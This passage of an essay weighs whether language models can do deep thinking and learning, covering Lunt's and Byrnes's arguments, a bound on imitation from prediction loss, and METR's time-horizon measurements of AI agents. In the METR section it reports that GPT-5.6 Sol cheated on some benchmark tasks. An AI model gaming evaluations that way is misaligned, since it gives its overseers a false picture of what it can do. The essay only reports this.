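The same disagreement came up in 2025 over the shape of language models. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt distinguished shallow thinking, such as conversation or arithmetic, from the deep thinking that produces clever jokes and scientific ideas, and argued that language models are built for the shallow kind. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers but is 49,152 numbers wide at its widest point.

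One of Lunt's examples is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1. Lunt expected that GPT-3 couldn't give this count in one pass unless it had memorised the answer. It may well have memorised it, since 27 is the standard textbook example, so a long random number would be a better test. This procedure also has some shortcuts. If a number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the next three steps always multiply it by 3, add 1 and divide by 4, so 13 becomes 10. Larger lookup tables of remainders can skip more steps, but nobody knows a formula for the full count.

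Lunt also thought that great width lets a model store many partial versions of an idea instead of forming one general version. The model might represent the difference between correlation and causation once for psychology and again for software testing, and then miss connections between the two. The experiments on permutations and modular addition give this some support, since small transformers learned each sequence length almost separately. But those transformers were far smaller than GPT-3, and the experiments did not test whether width caused this.

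Commenters replied that the brain is much wider and shallower than GPT-3. It has about 86 billion neurons and takes 100 steps in half a second, so its width over that time is nearly a billion times its depth. The ratio for GPT-3 is 512 for a single token, or about a million across the 2,048 tokens it can process in parallel. Lunt answered that signals in the brain can keep circulating for as long as a person thinks, and that stand-up comedians write for hours every day to produce one hour of good jokes a year. Both examples again concern taking longer, and have little to do with width. One commenter argued that models aren't wide enough, which leaves them with a poor representation of the situation they are reasoning about.

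The argument then turned to memory. Lunt had compared a language model to someone who has to write down one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything except the words. After commenters pointed out that the model stores vectors for earlier tokens, Lunt narrowed the claim about forgetting to the numbers inside each layer's small network, which the model discards. The model can recompute these in a step or two, so losing them matters little.

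Lunt had a better point about the order of the layers. If layer 40 computes a tentative guess at one token that a text is about politics, only the layers above it can combine this guess with the politician's name that comes next. In a brain, the guess could still be active in the same place when the name arrives.

In a follow-up, Lunt defined deep thinking as the laborious search that produces new insights. Learning Go from nothing requires it, while playing well afterwards mostly uses insights the player already has. Lunt called language models basically incapable of deep thinking and predicted that through 2027 they would produce no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 have already contradicted that forecast. Lunt has since put more emphasis on the objection that models don't update their weights while they think. The results are weaker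 evidence against this objection, because the search Lunt describes could have taken place during training.

### When close imitation is enough

The second rebuttal is that a model can do an expert's work without the expert's process, just as an approximate answer to a serial problem may be accurate enough to use. Whether it holds depends on what "close" means. Pretraining measures closeness by the average prediction loss in bits,

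loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it.

Even an ideal predictor has some loss, because experts don't always write the same thing. What matters is the gap between the model's loss and this minimum. Over a whole text, the gaps add up to N times the average. If the total is small enough, the rebuttal is a theorem. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that for any outcome

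difference in probability ≤ √(0.35 × total gap in bits),

where the difference is between the expert and a model that writes the text itself. With a total gap of 0.03 bits, this is about 10 percentage points. If the expert solves 60 percent of some set of problems, the model then solves at least 50 percent, whatever happens inside it.

The condition is extremely strict, though, and gets stricter as the text gets longer. A total gap of 0.03 bits allows an average of 0.00003 bits per token over 1,000 tokens, and a thousandth of that over a month's work of a million tokens. The guarantee also covers only problems like those used to measure the gap.

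With a larger gap, the average can hide a complete failure. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens, of which only five are decisive, such as the choice of an induction or of an unusual substitution. One model gives each of these five a probability of 1/2. Another gives each 1/1,000 and is equally good at everything else. Each decisive token adds an extra log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, to the second model's loss, so its average over the whole proof is only about 0.045 bits per token higher. But the first model gets all five choices right once in 32 attempts and the second once in 10¹⁵, which makes the second about 30 trillion times less likely to write the proof.

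A third model could have exactly the same loss as the second by giving every token a probability about 3 percent lower than the first model does. It would be just as unlikely as the second to write this proof word for word, but if the missing probability goes to harmless rewordings, it will write correct proofs nearly as often as the first. The average loss therefore doesn't show whether a model is worse at predicting the wording or at doing the mathematics.

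Decisive tokens are often the ones that took the most unseen work, so a model that imitates most of a text very well may be weakest there. It might compensate with a different proof that avoids the difficult choices, or with repeated attempts if it has a reliable checker. The first model needs only a few dozen attempts, but the second would first have to reason its way to the decisive tokens, using either the expert's process or a different one that works.

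### Joe today, Joe next month and the month between

Byrnes gives the example of Joe, a typical person who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. Byrnes thinks that today's language models are good at imitating Joe, both as he is now and as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory. But Byrnes thinks they can't imitate the learning that happens during that month, at least not in a way that would also work for someone who spends years building a new field.

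The second Joe is easy to imitate because many people have taken that course and then written about the subject. A model learns from their writing what someone who knows introductory category theory would say. It may also learn how students usually progress, such as which confusions tend to disappear by the second week. It could then predict Joe's progress fairly well without learning the way Joe does. A model has no such examples for a field that no one has studied yet.

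For most uses, the second Joe is enough. An employer who needs some category theory doesn't care whether the model could have spent a month learning it. Alex, who disagreed with Byrnes about textbooks, also thought models might automate AI research without much learning of this kind. He argued that the field already has well-developed concepts and that plenty of useful discoveries in it require little new understanding.

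Byrnes's objection is stronger over longer periods. He imagines sealing a large group of brilliant people in a virtual world for 100 years. They would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, and he doesn't believe that a group of language models with fixed weights would. He accepts that future models might reproduce what the same people do in a minute. People rarely form and absorb a new concept that quickly, so their ability to learn gives them little advantage. It is less obvious when, between a minute and a century, the advantage begins.

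### Does a day's programming involve learning?

A commenter applied Byrnes's argument to tasks that take an expert eight hours. Programmers who spend a day on unfamiliar software have to find their way around it, try changes and learn from failed tests. The commenter wrote that ten years ago, the same argument would have seemed to show that no forward pass could ever approximate such work. Since models can now do it, the commenter asked why imitating a Q-network should be so much harder.

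Byrnes replied that this shouldn't count as learning for a model. One well-known training dataset contained about 2 billion lines of public code, which would take a person about 100 years to read without sleeping. He thinks someone who had read it all could finish these eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. They would only have to combine things they already knew, much as anyone can picture an absurd scene they have never seen if its parts are familiar. He adds that models tend to fail more in private code with many connected peculiarities that appear nowhere on the internet.

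The reply is plausible, but whatever a model manages to do, one can say afterwards that the task required no learning. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring in advance how much learning a task requires. They would have programmers do two similar tasks in a company's private software. If the first takes eight hours and the second seven, the work involved little learning, but if the second takes two, most of the first eight hours went into learning. The researchers would then give models tasks of both kinds that took people equally long the first time. If Byrnes is right, models will do much worse on the tasks that require more learning, and their notes from the first task will help them less than a person's experience helps the person.

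### How long a task can AI agents finish?

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do each task, and the average time of those who succeed becomes its length. For every model, METR then fits a curve of roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

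where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's time horizon (the length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of 40 hours and β = 1, it would succeed on 80 percent of ten-hour tasks and 20 percent of 160-hour tasks.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert) describes the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents new measurements for METR. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the result for GPT-6 Astra.

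| Model | Released or measured | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (likely range 5 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 if it counts as success |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

According to Faisal, the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will go from a work week to a work month in about seven months.

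The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. Most of the human times for the newest tasks are estimates.

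The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

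These horizons show that agents can finish long pieces of connected work. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or models could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem. A model that could only produce plausible next lines, with no way to use what happened earlier, would make little progress on such a task.

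They don't show that agents go through the same steps as people. METR says that agents usually take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete, often writing a program in one go that a person would build up by trial and error. On a task that takes a person eight hours, the person may run 50 experiments and the agent only three. We also can't infer much about Joe's month from the horizon. METR gives people and agents self-contained tasks with clear instructions, which someone new to the project could do. If agents reach a horizon of a month on such tasks in 2027, they will have finished work that takes a person a month, but that work may not require the person to learn anything new.

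Results from ordinary workplaces are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent. Success varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. At the research institute Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the institute's own tasks, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

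Models have also made less progress where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Byrnes could say that such work depends on the understanding people build up over years in a job. But the models may also have lacked background information or practice with useful feedback, and none of these studies distinguishes between these explanations.

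The agents' successes don't show what imitation alone can do, because reinforcement learning produced much of the improvement in coding and mathematics. In November, OpenAI published its models' perplexity after pretraining, which is 2 raised to the power of the prediction loss in bits. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, or roughly 90 times. The losses may not be perfectly comparable, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and tested on a small sample. But if they are approximately right, nearly all of that growth came from what happened after pretraining.

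Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so imitation may have contributed more to the latest gains. To measure how much it contributed, researchers could give METR's tasks to a recent model that has had no reinforcement learning. They would have to choose its training text carefully, because the web now contains a lot of writing by models trained with reinforcement learning, and a model trained on that text would imitate those models as well as people.
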